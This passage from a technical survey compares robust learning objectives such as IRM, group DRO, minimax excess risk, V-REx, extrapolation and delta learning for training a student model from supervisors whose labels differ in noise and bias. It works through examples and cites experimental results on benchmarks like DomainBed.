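Later variants of IRM address overfitting. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) shows that IRM turns into ERM once the network fits its training data too closely, and that versions which work in the usual settings get worse with a slightly larger network or slightly less data. It proposes estimating the penalty from a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* reports the same weakness and looks for a sparser model. In the comparison by Zhang and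 colleagues, these two variants scored 68.7% and 68.8% with small batches, against 68.3% for plain IRMv1. Their advantage should be larger on bigger networks, which is relevant here because weak-to-strong training uses a very large network as the student.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues provide the most favourable recent evidence in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). They trained classifiers to predict a film's genre from its plot description, a news article's topic and a book review's helpfulness. The shortcuts came from the label itself, a hidden common cause or a biased selection of examples. To create a shortcut from the label, for instance, they inserted "pine" or "ash" throughout a plot description, depending on the genre. The word matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test.

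IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but lost 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. The researchers also varied the share of wrong training labels. The table gives test accuracy (%) for shortcuts that the label generates, with λ = 100.

| Wrong training labels | ERM, film genres | IRM, film genres | ERM, news topics | IRM, news topics |
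|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.6 | 68.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| 20% | 14.9 | 73.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 73.8 | 30.9 | 80.5 |

As the labels get worse, the text predicts them less well and the inserted word becomes a relatively better predictor, so ERM relies on the word while IRM does not. With clean labels on the news task, though, IRM is seven points worse than ERM, which suggests that the penalty does more harm than good when the true signal is already strong.

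Grunenwald and colleagues added the noise before splitting the data, so at every noise rate both environments had the same share of wrong labels. This corresponds to two equally accurate supervisors who make mistakes at random. The experiment therefore shows that IRM can tolerate a good deal of label noise when every source has the same amount, but it doesn't test the unequal noise that causes the collapse described above. It also uses two environments and only one designed shortcut, which is a favourable ratio by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count.

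Two other choices help IRM. First, the language model DistilBERT stays frozen and training adjusts only a linear layer on its 768 features, which leaves much less room for memorization than fine-tuning the whole network. Second, the researchers chose λ by accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed. The scores from that search are less uniform than the main results. For shortcuts with a hidden common cause, ERM beat IRM at every λ, on all three tasks and at all four noise rates. Those scores average over several shortcut strengths, which may explain the difference.

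Two further tests used more natural cues. In biographies where gender predicted profession, IRM raised average test accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%, again with the same label noise in both environments. In film reviews, the researchers inserted the names of actors, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A λ of 10 raised accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but much of the model's reliance on the names remained. A λ of 100 removed most of that reliance and lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

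## Group DRO when supervisors differ in label noise

Unequal label noise can make IRM discard the truth along with the cues, and it misleads group DRO more directly. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, on the assumption that the model serves that group badly. More training on the group often helps when it is a set of unusual photographs. But the loss on a careless supervisor's labels is high because no student can predict them reliably. Extra weight doesn't reduce that loss, so the weight keeps growing.

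### A perfect supervisor and a random one

Suppose one supervisor always gives the true label T, which is +1 or −1, and another tosses a coin. The student predicts aT. Under squared loss, its risks are:

perfect supervisor: (1 − a)²

random supervisor: 1 + a²

For any positive a, the second risk is larger by 2a. Group DRO therefore minimizes 1 + a², which is smallest at a = 0, so the student learns nothing.

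In practice the collapse is gradual. For the student that minimizes the weighted loss, *a* equals the perfect supervisor's weight. With equal weights, *a* is 0.5 and the risks are 0.25 and 1.25. If the step size η is 0.5, the first round of updates lowers the perfect supervisor's weight from 0.50 to about 0.38, and after a thousand rounds it is near 0.001. The student's predictions still have the right sign at that point, but with limited data a tiny chance pattern in the random labels can outweigh them. Suppose the random labels have a correlation of 0.01 with answer length, which is a typical size to arise by chance with 10,000 labels. Group DRO's solution is then about 0.0001T + 0.01C, where C is the length cue, and the student is right half the time.

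A supervisor that is careless but better than chance does less harm. If its errors are random, group DRO sets *a* to the skill of the least accurate supervisor (twice its accuracy minus one). With supervisors that are 95% and 65% accurate, *a* is 0.3, and the student is right on every answer if it has enough data. However, it learns mainly from the less accurate supervisor's labels.

### Experiments with one noisy group

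Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) measured this drawback in *Focus on the Common Good*. They trained a linear classifier on two-dimensional points whose correct label depended on whether the coordinates summed to more than zero. The points were split into three groups of 450, 450 and 100, and 20% of the training labels in the first group were flipped. A linear classifier cannot memorize the flipped labels, so the loss on the first group stayed higher than on the other two throughout training. Group DRO therefore trained only on the first group and ignored the 550 clean examples in the others.

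Common Gradient Descent, an alternative to group DRO, favours the group whose training step would most reduce the average loss over all groups. It compares gradients, the directions in which each group's loss would push the model's parameters, and gives more weight to a group whose gradient points the same way as the others'. This kept the method from concentrating on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for group DRO, and the variance of the learned parameters across six runs fell from 1.88 to 0.32.

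The researchers repeated the test on handwritten digits with a deep network. Worst-group accuracy was 88.8% with the new method and 85.9% with group DRO. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes the same experiment and adds that the random label flipping applied to all of the first group's training examples. If those labels carried no information, group DRO must still have learned much from the other two groups, so the complete collapse in the calculation above is an extreme case.

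Common Gradient Descent is a poor substitute when most supervisors share a bias, because gradients can agree across groups whose labels share the same mistake. Piratla and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges to a stationary point of the average loss, with every group weighted equally. Under squared loss and with a linear student, that point is the solution ERM would give with equal amounts of data from each group. In the earlier example with nine judges who favour long answers and one who favours short ones, the method would therefore return the student that judges by length.

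Noise that affects every group equally can also hurt group DRO. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% after 30% of the training labels were flipped at random.

### Subtracting the lowest achievable risk

The most direct repair is to compare each group's risk with the lowest risk that any model of the same kind could reach on that group. The difference is the excess risk, or regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimizing the largest excess risk:

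minimize over f: maxₑ [ Rₑ(f) − Rₑ* ]

where Rₑ* is the lowest achievable risk on group e.

In the example above, R* is 0 for the perfect supervisor and 1 for the random one, so the excess risks are (1 − a)² and a². Setting a = 0.5 minimizes the larger of the two. The student's predictions are then underconfident but always have the right sign.

Agarwal and Zhang give a small example. One source always reports 0.1, and another reports 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both. The expected squared error of 0.3 is 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, and that of 0.6 is 0.25 and 0.26. Group DRO selects 0.6 because its largest error is 0.26 rather than 0.29. Compared with 0.3, this lowers the error on the noisy source by 0.03 but raises it on the clean one by 0.21. Minimizing the largest excess risk selects 0.3 instead.

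They also prove that if some model has low excess risk on every distribution, the model learned from n examples does too, up to a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

Agarwal and Zhang concede that subtracting the minimum risk on each distribution is not always better. Suppose three candidate models have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. The third candidate seems the sensible choice, and group DRO selects it. The excess-risk objective selects the second, because the first candidate sets a baseline of zero on the first distribution, and neither of the others comes close to it. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could produce such cases. With supervisors there is a more basic cause, which is that the baseline for each supervisor comes from a student trained only on that supervisor's labels, and this student learns to reproduce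 the supervisor's mistakes. The more predictable those mistakes are, the more the objective penalizes a model for not making them.

### Estimating the lowest achievable risk

Nobody knows Rₑ* in advance, and an error in estimating it changes the solution. If we estimate the random supervisor's lowest risk as r instead of 1, the solution becomes a = r/2. An estimate of 0.6 gives a = 0.3, and an estimate of 0 gives a = 0, which is the group DRO solution.

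A large reference network can wrongly estimate a supervisor's lowest achievable loss as 0. Unlike the shared student, a reference model trained on only one supervisor's labels has no conflicting labels to reconcile, so it can memorize even random labels and reach zero training loss. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) defines the lowest risk on the training data and estimates it in a first stage, before the minimax training. This is reasonable for models too simple to memorize the labels, but for a capable student the reference loss has to be measured on items that the reference model was not trained on.

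*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a different procedure that trains the reference models alongside the shared one. Each step draws a new example from every group and compares the shared model's loss on it with the loss of that group's reference model. The reference models are poor at first, which biases the comparison, but the bias shrinks as they improve. With m groups, the error after t steps is proportional to √(log m / t), ignoring slowly growing factors. This rate is nearly the best possible. The proof assumes convex risks and a supply of fresh examples, and fine-tuning a neural network on a fixed dataset satisfies neither assumption.

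With a fixed dataset, one can estimate each group's reference loss by cross-validation. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, did this for groups of patients who had taken different medical tests, some of which reveal little about the disease. On two of their three datasets, they split each group into five parts and held each part out in turn. They used the other four parts to choose one of 14 training methods and train a predictor with it, then measured the predictor's loss on the held-out part. They averaged these losses and subtracted a margin for sampling error, because a reference that is too high makes a badly served group look well served.

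Group DRO on excess risk subtracts an estimated reference risk from each group's risk and minimizes the largest result. Only differences between the groups' estimation errors affect the solution. If every reference is too high by 0.2, for example, the solution doesn't change. If the errors differ, the largest true excess risk can exceed the best possible value by at most the gap between the largest error and the smallest.

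In one simulation, the biggest group had 4,000 patients and almost uninformative tests, while the smallest had 100 patients and very informative ones. Group DRO left the smallest group's loss 0.51 above its lowest achievable value, while the biggest group's loss was within 0.02 of its lowest achievable value. Subtracting the estimated references reduced the largest gap from 0.51 to 0.39.

On heart-disease records from four hospitals, the correction raised the largest excess loss from 0.197 with plain group DRO to 0.276. The margin for sampling error had cut the reference for the Swiss hospital, which had only 123 patients, from 0.238 to 0.076. Both losses depend on the same unreliable references. A supervisor who has labelled about a hundred items would create the same problem.

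### Limiting the adversary

We can think of an adversary as choosing the group weights to maximize the student's loss. A second kind of repair restricts which weights the adversary can choose.

One restriction is a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If the penalty is ν times the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the weights are from equal, the solution for the perfect and the random supervisor is a = 2ν/(1 + 4ν). This is positive whenever ν is. With ν = 1, a is 0.4, and as ν grows the solution approaches the ERM value of 0.5. The penalty also reduces protection for any supervisor whose labels the student really is underfitting.

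Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, analysed group DRO with and without such a penalty when an opponent may corrupt the labels in any way. Their student is a single artificial neuron, which applies a known function to a weighted sum of its inputs. They give an efficient algorithm that finds weights ŵ satisfying

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + ε

Here w* is the neuron that minimizes the group DRO objective, OPT is its loss on its worst group, C is a constant that does not depend on the number of groups, and ε is an error that more data can reduce. The result requires extreme inputs to be rare in every group and the inputs to vary in all directions. Even with one group, no efficient algorithm can reduce the constant in the corresponding loss bound to 1.

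The guarantee is weak when one supervisor is very noisy, because OPT is then large and ŵ may be far from w*. More importantly, w* is the group DRO solution, which need not be close to the truth. For the perfect and the random supervisor, the corresponding solution is the student that learns nothing. The theorem shows only that an algorithm can approximate the group DRO solution despite corrupted labels.

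A stronger adversary can reweight individual examples instead of whole groups, and it will choose those with wrong labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) prevents this by restricting the adversary to groups with a short description, such as pictures with a dark background. In practice, a small network sets the weights, and a penalty limits how much information about each example the network can use. Randomly mislabelled examples have no simple feature in common, so the adversary cannot single them out.

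This assumes that the groups needing protection are simple and that label errors don't form simple groups. The second assumption often fails for supervisors. If the adversary can see who gave each label, "everything that B labelled" is about as simple as a group can be, and if B is uniformly careless, B's labels will dominate training again. Hiding the supervisor's identity prevents this, but the adversary can then no longer compare supervisors. And if B misjudges short answers in particular, B's errors form a simple group even when B's identity is hidden.

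Jo and colleagues weight examples without using the loss. An example gets more weight when its features resemble those of examples with the same label in a small validation set, which has correct labels and comes mostly from underrepresented groups. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this kept worst-group accuracy at 85.3%. The method also performed reasonably well when the noise affected only the minority groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a trusted set in a similar way and recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set. Both methods depend on gold labels when applied to weak supervision.

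### Worst cases over the true label

A third approach is to accept that some supervisors are noisier than others and guard against the remaining uncertainty about the true label. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo, Yi and Wang (2024) first estimate the probability of each possible true label, as Dawid and Skene do. Because this estimate may be wrong, they train the student against the least favourable probabilities within a chosen distance of it.

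Suppose the estimated probability of yes in a yes-or-no task may be off by up to 0.15. If the estimate is 0.9, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1, and a cautious student under log loss predicts 0.75. If the estimate is 0.6, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. Because this range includes 0.5, the cautious prediction is 0.5, and the student learns nothing from the item. Guo and colleagues' algorithm likewise labels only items where the evidence clearly favours one answer, and filters out the rest.

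A random annotator no longer does harm, because its answers are equally likely whatever the truth is and so leave the probabilities unchanged. But the method assumes that the estimated probabilities are roughly right. When nine biased judges agree on a wrong answer and the model treats their errors as independent, the estimated probability of that answer will be close to 1. A margin of 0.15 then makes the student only slightly less confident in that answer.

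### Protecting an accurate dissenter

The main reason to keep some worst-case protection is that averaging and voting can both silence the one supervisor who is right. Excess risk can protect such a dissenter better than group DRO does. Suppose there are two kinds of judge, whose average labels are:

accurate: 0.9T

careless: 0.3T + 0.5C

Length is again unrelated to the truth, so the accurate judges are right 95% of the time and the careless ones 65%. A third kind of judge goes by length alone and is right half the time. The table gives the student's prediction under squared loss for three panels of ten judges. A student is right on every answer if T has more weight than C, and on half of them if T has less.

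| Panel | ERM | Group DRO | Excess risk | Baseline from gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine accurate, one careless | 0.84T + 0.05C | 0.37T + 0.44C | 0.60T + 0.25C | 0.72T + 0.15C |
| Nine careless, one accurate | 0.36T + 0.45C | 0.37T + 0.44C | 0.60T + 0.25C | 0.72T + 0.15C |
| Nine accurate, one by length alone | 0.81T + 0.10C | 0.50T + 0.45C | 0.45T + 0.50C | 0.70T + 0.22C |

In the first panel, a single careless judge makes group DRO fail, while ERM has no difficulty. In the second, only one of the ten judges is accurate. ERM fits the other nine, and group DRO barely helps, raising the accurate judge's weight from 10% to 11%. Group DRO returns the same student for both panels because it ignores how many judges of each kind there are. Minimizing the largest excess risk gives half of the weight to each kind, which is enough to recover the truth in both panels.

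The third panel shows the weakness of the excess-risk objective. The judge that labels by length makes no random errors, so a simulator can match its labels perfectly and its lowest achievable risk is zero. The objective therefore protects this judge about as much as it would protect a lone expert, and the student learns to follow length.

Gold labels can separate the two cases. The last column subtracts a different baseline, the lowest risk that a student using only the truth could reach on each judge's labels. Under squared loss, this baseline is one minus the square of the judge's skill, which is 0.19 for an accurate judge, 0.91 for a careless one and 1 for the judge who goes by length. With this baseline, the student is right on every answer in all three panels.

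The excess-risk objective helps an accurate dissenter only if the student can also learn to predict the dissenter's labels. If an expert relies on evidence that the student can't represent, or would need far more examples to recognize, the lowest risk the student can reach on the expert's labels will be high, even when it is estimated well on held-out data. The objective will then treat the expert like the supervisor who tosses a coin.

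## Risk-variance penalties and doing better than the best supervisor

V-REx penalizes a student for fitting some supervisors' labels better than others'. In the earlier example with ten equally accurate judges, the penalty stopped the student from relying on the cue and made it always right. But supervisors usually differ in accuracy, and a student that has learned the truth should fit the more accurate ones' labels more closely. Penalizing that difference can leave the student less accurate than any of its supervisors.

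### Three benchmarks

For a least-squares student, Li and Cai give an exact condition for each of the three kinds of success they distinguish. Let l be the part of the combined labels' error that the student learns, u the part that training removes, and g the error of a student trained on gold labels. The combined labels then have error l + u, and the student has error g + l.

| Benchmark | Condition |
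|---|---|
| Beating the combined labels | u is greater than g |
| Beating the best single supervisor | g + l is less than that supervisor's error |
| Matching gold-label training | l is zero |

If g is 1, l is 0 and u is 0.5, the student matches gold-label training, but its error of 1 is higher than the 0.5 error of the labels it learned from. If g stays at 1 but l is 0.5 and u is 2, the student's error is 1.5 and its labels' error is 2.5. The student is then better than its labels, but any supervisor with an error of 1.2 is still better than the student.

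Choosing the supervisors' weights to maximize the first kind of improvement would be a mistake. Li and Cai prove that, with non-negative weights, relying on a single supervisor always achieves the maximum, and that the result can be far worse than the best mixture. With negative weights, the improvement usually has no upper limit, because we can make the combined labels as bad as we like.

### Two supervisors who follow the same cue

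Suppose supervisor A follows a cue with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives the true label. Supervisor B follows the same cue with probability 0.4. The cue is unrelated to the truth, so A is right 90% of the time and B 80%. With T for the truth and C for the cue, their average labels are:

A: 0.8T + 0.2C

B: 0.6T + 0.4C

Under squared loss, ERM predicts 0.7T + 0.3C and is right on every answer. It beats A because A's lapses are random and the student averages them out.

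If a student predicts aT + bC, its risk on B's labels exceeds its risk on A's by 0.4(a − b). The two risks are equal only if the truth and the cue have equal weight, and the best student with equal weights predicts 0.5T + 0.5C. Its prediction is zero whenever the truth and the cue disagree, which happens on half of the inputs. If we break these ties at random, the student is right 75% of the time, less often than either supervisor.

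As with the earlier judges of unequal accuracy, relying on the cue closes the gap in risk, so equalizing risk favours the worse supervisor. The result holds for any number of supervisors of this kind, however often each follows the cue and even if one never does, because a given increase in how often a supervisor follows the cue always lowers their skill by the same amount.

The damage grows gradually with β. Where truth and cue disagree, the prediction's magnitude is 0.4 under ERM, 0.08 under V-REx with β at 100, and 0.001 with β at 10,000. Its sign is still right with unlimited data, but sampling error can easily flip it when data is limited.

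### Extrapolating from the worse supervisor to the better

B has the same bias as A at twice the strength, so the difference between their average labels equals A's bias. Subtracting it from A's average label leaves only the truth:

2(0.8T + 0.2C) − (0.6T + 0.4C) = T

Li and Cai give the same example in general form. If the errors that reach the student are u from one supervisor and 2u from the other, the best non-negative weights leave an error of u, while weights of 2 and −1 leave none. In numerical analysis, Richardson extrapolation uses the same arithmetic to cancel the error in two approximations of different precision.

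Each objective amounts to training on some weighted combination of A's and B's labels. The table gives those weights and the resulting student.

| Objective | Weight on A | Weight on B | Prediction | Squared error against the truth | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, very large β | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5T + 0.5C | 0.50 | 75% |
| Group DRO | 0 | 1 | 0.6T + 0.4C | 0.32 | 100% |
| ERM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7T + 0.3C | 0.18 | 100% |
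| A's labels only | 1 | 0 | 0.8T + 0.2C | 0.08 | 100% |
| Extrapolation | 2 | −1 | T | 0 | 100% |

V-REx and MM-REx also extrapolate, but in the wrong direction. MM-REx puts its negative weight on A, the better supervisor, because the student fits A's labels best. As the floor on the weights drops from 0 to −0.5, the MM-REx student's results go from those in the group DRO row to those in the V-REx row, and they stay there for lower floors.

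Gold labels can reverse the direction. If we subtract the gold-label baselines described for group DRO (0.36 for A and 0.64 for B), V-REx with a very large β predicts 0.85T + 0.15C. This prediction puts weights of 1.25 on A and −0.25 on B, and it is closer to the truth than A's average label.

Extrapolation matters more when the supervisors are worse. If A follows the cue with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8, they are right 70% and 60% of the time. Students trained on A's labels alone or on both sets together give the cue more weight than the truth, so they get half of the answers right. Twice A's average label minus B's is 0.6T + 0.4C, which gives the truth more weight and so gets every yes-or-no answer right. This works even though it doesn't remove the cue completely, which would take weights of 4 on A and −3 on B.

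Extrapolation can add noise. In the first example, on inputs where the truth and the cue disagree, the number of labelled items needed to establish the sign of the answer is proportional to the variance of the combined label divided by its squared mean. If A and B lapse independently, this ratio is 1.8 for A's labels alone, 2.5 for the average of A and B, and 3.5 for the extrapolated labels. But if B follows the cue on every item where A does, the ratio is 4.0 for the average and only 1.6 for extrapolation. Correlated lapses make averaging less useful, but they partly cancel in the difference between A's and B's labels, which extrapolation uses. *EpiCoDe* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that contrast the outputs of a stronger and a weaker language model, where the variance of the error is lowest if the two models' errors are perfectly correlated.

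We must also know which supervisor is better. If we confuse A and B in the first example, we get 0.4T + 0.6C, which is right on half of the answers. A hundred gold labels would rank the two correctly more than 95% of the time. However, accuracy can be a misleading guide, because supervisors should be ranked by the errors the student inherits from them. Li and Cai prove that weights chosen to minimize the supervisors' own error can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights, measured by how much the student's error exceeds that of gold-label training. In one of their synthetic panels, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34.

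Finally, the bias has to grow in proportion along the ordering. Any part that is equally strong in both supervisors remains, and a bias that only B has enters with its sign reversed. Somerstep and colleagues point out that mixing two biased sources generally does not give a consistent estimate of the truth. The biases cancel exactly only if they point the same way and their ratio is known. We can partly check this with a third supervisor. If the bias is linear and the third supervisor follows the cue with probability 0.6, its average label should equal twice B's minus A's. This check needs no gold labels, but it cannot detect a constant shared error.

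### Experiments with V-REx and MM-REx

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues mostly test environments with equally reliable labels. On Colored MNIST, V-REx had lower training accuracy than ERM (71.5% versus 87.4%) but did much better when the colours reversed. The researchers also tried 340 random settings of each method on three harder versions, where the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments. When these differences were largest, no setting of IRM did better than chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions.

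V-REx was also used to train simulated robots whose observations contained noisy measurements of their state plus noise-free copies of one or two of its variables. The copies predicted reward better than the noisy measurements, but they were multiplied by a factor that differed between environments (1 and 2 in training, 3 in the test). V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on both tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger.

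On Colored MNIST, the penalty's effect depended heavily on when it was applied. Applying it before the network had learned useful features pushed the network towards a constant prediction. It had little effect once the network had begun to memorize examples. The best time was about when overfitting began, after roughly 100 passes through the data. The researchers did not test whether this pattern holds on other tasks.

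Risk extrapolation failed when the noise in the target differed between environments. In one artificial dataset with known weights, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of the target from each environment's risk. This reduced the error on the non-causal inputs to 1.0, but it raised the error on the causal inputs from 0.04 to 0.77 and caused similar harm on datasets where the method had worked. The correction would have no effect for supervisors who answer yes and no equally often, because their labels all have the same variance.

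They prove that equal risks identify the true causes in a linear model, given three different interventions on every input and none on the target. They consider the last condition "not overly restrictive", but treating supervisors as environments violates it, so their theory doesn't cover this case.

Wong and colleagues tested V-REx on examples that differ in difficulty, using two versions of Colored MNIST. In both versions, the share of wrong labels depended on the digit, and in the second, the mix of digits also differed between environments. In the first version, the V-REx penalty was zero for a predictor that used only the digit and 0.0054 for one that used only the colour. In the second, the penalties were 0.0011 and 0.0004, so V-REx gave the lower penalty to the wrong predictor, the one that used colour.

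Their remedy, weighted risk invariance, multiplies the loss on each example by an estimate of how common its stable features are in the other environment. It then penalizes the squared difference between the two weighted risks. Since nobody knows the stable features in advance, training alternates between estimating their frequencies and updating the predictor, and is not guaranteed to converge. The table gives test accuracy (%), with models chosen on validation data from the test environment.

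| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mixes of digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

This could help if one supervisor received harder questions than another, but it cannot correct for a difference in skill. When A and B label the same items, each item has the same weight for both, so the method returns the same 75% accurate student as V-REx.

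Yoshida and Slavakis apply the weighting schemes of V-REx and MM-REx to the IRMv1 penalty instead of to the risks. They square the slope on each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, as extrapolation requires. They report better accuracy than earlier IRM variants on four image datasets. With supervisors A and B, however, a strong penalty of this kind also selects 0.5T + 0.5C. That student predicts the label exactly where truth and cue agree and predicts zero elsewhere, so the slope is zero on every example.

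### Extrapolation in weights, outputs and preference data

Several recent methods extrapolate from weaker to stronger supervision when the order is already known, usually because one model is larger or has had more training. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) compares a language model's parameters before and after alignment training and moves them further in the same direction. This requires no further training, and only the step size needs tuning. *EpiCoDe* combines this extrapolation with a contrast between the models' outputs, and argues that the step must stay small for the improvement to be reliable.

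*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) extrapolates in the outputs. It uses a small model before and after preference training to write examples for a larger one. The score of each possible next word is

log p(after) − (1 − α) · log p(before)

where p is the probability that each version gives the word. Words that the trained version considers very unlikely are excluded. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary text from the trained version, and lower values subtract more of the untrained version. Values from 0 to 0.5 produced better responses than values from 0.6 to 1. With 3-billion-parameter models as supervisors and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as students, the method improved on the untrained students by about 16.5% on average across two tests of instruction following. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement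 learning directly to the output of a larger, frozen model. It does this for flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise.

The clearest results on beating the best supervisor come from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two small models answer the same prompts, then trained a larger student to prefer the answers from the bigger of the two. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before this training.

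| Source of the preferred answers | Source of the rejected answers | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B (scores 57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (scores 45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (scores 55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (scores 38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (scores 45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (scores 34.3) | 59.3 |
| Much stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | Lower-ranked answers | 63.0 |

The student outscored the better of its two supervisors in each of the first three rows. In two of them it was already better before training, so its gains from training, 3.9 and 2.1 points, are more informative there. The preferred answers alone would not have been enough. In a separate test with answers from weak models, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

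This training starts from the student's own predictions and pushes them towards the better supervisor and away from the worse one. A mistake that both supervisors make equally often cancels out, so the student does not learn it from the pairs, though a student that already makes the mistake may keep making it. Extrapolating from A's labels would instead pass the mistake on in full.

Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the student and both supervisors are linear classifiers. They measure each classifier's skill by the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. Training can improve the student if the difference between the supervisors' skills, multiplied by one minus the square of the student's skill, exceeds the student's skill multiplied by an overlap term. The overlap measures how much the difference between the supervisors' errors points in the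 same direction as the student's own errors. For a student with a skill of 0.8 and supervisors whose skills differ by 0.1, the overlap must be below 0.045. In high dimensions, errors in random directions rarely overlap that much, but a widespread bias is not random. If the better supervisor relies on a cue more than the worse one does, and the student relies on it too, extrapolation may make the student worse.

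The approach can also overshoot. Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. It then averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Training a student to prefer better answers also lowered its score in some cases, such as when answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were preferred over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Model size was otherwise a good guide to quality, agreeing with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of the pairs from the best-performing dataset.

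*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to mathematical reasoning, with Nemotron-8B as the student. Training the student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that had been checked for correctness. Using stronger models for the preferred answers made little further difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and coding. The strongest of these models had 49 billion parameters, so its supervision was no longer weak.

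A further test casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from the ordering. Lee and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model and varied which were correct. The student scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training and 73.0% after learning to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. It still reached 71.9% when both answers were incorrect, and it also improved when it learned to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones. Correctness therefore accounted for at most 1.1 of the 1.9 points gained. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the quality of the reasoning. But if the gain came mainly from extrapolating towards correct answers, reversing the order should have made the student worse.

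## Tests on real datasets and on real annotators

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the cue themselves. Large comparisons have tested the same objectives on photographs, medical images and text without an added cue, and in most of them ordinary training does at least as well. A few studies treat people as the environments, which is closer to weak supervision.

### DomainBed

Domain generalization means training on several sources of data and predicting on a new one. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for it, but they had used different networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed called DomainBed. Both had co-written the original IRM paper.

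DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two consist of handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The rest contain real images, such as wild animals at different camera sites, or objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) hid one source, trained on the others, tested on the hidden one, and repeated this for every source. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm each time and ran the whole study three times. For the first version, they compared nine algorithms and trained 45,900 networks. For the published version, they compared 14 algorithms, with V-REx among the additions, and trained 58,000 networks. The table gives test accuracy (%) from the published version, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training sources.

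| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 65.6 |

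None of the other 13 algorithms beat ERM's average by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Switching from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 made more difference, raising ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points.

Most of the gap between ERM and the three objectives comes from DomainNet. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) leaves that dataset out, and its averages are 70.9 for ERM and V-REx, 70.6 for IRM and 70.1 for group DRO.

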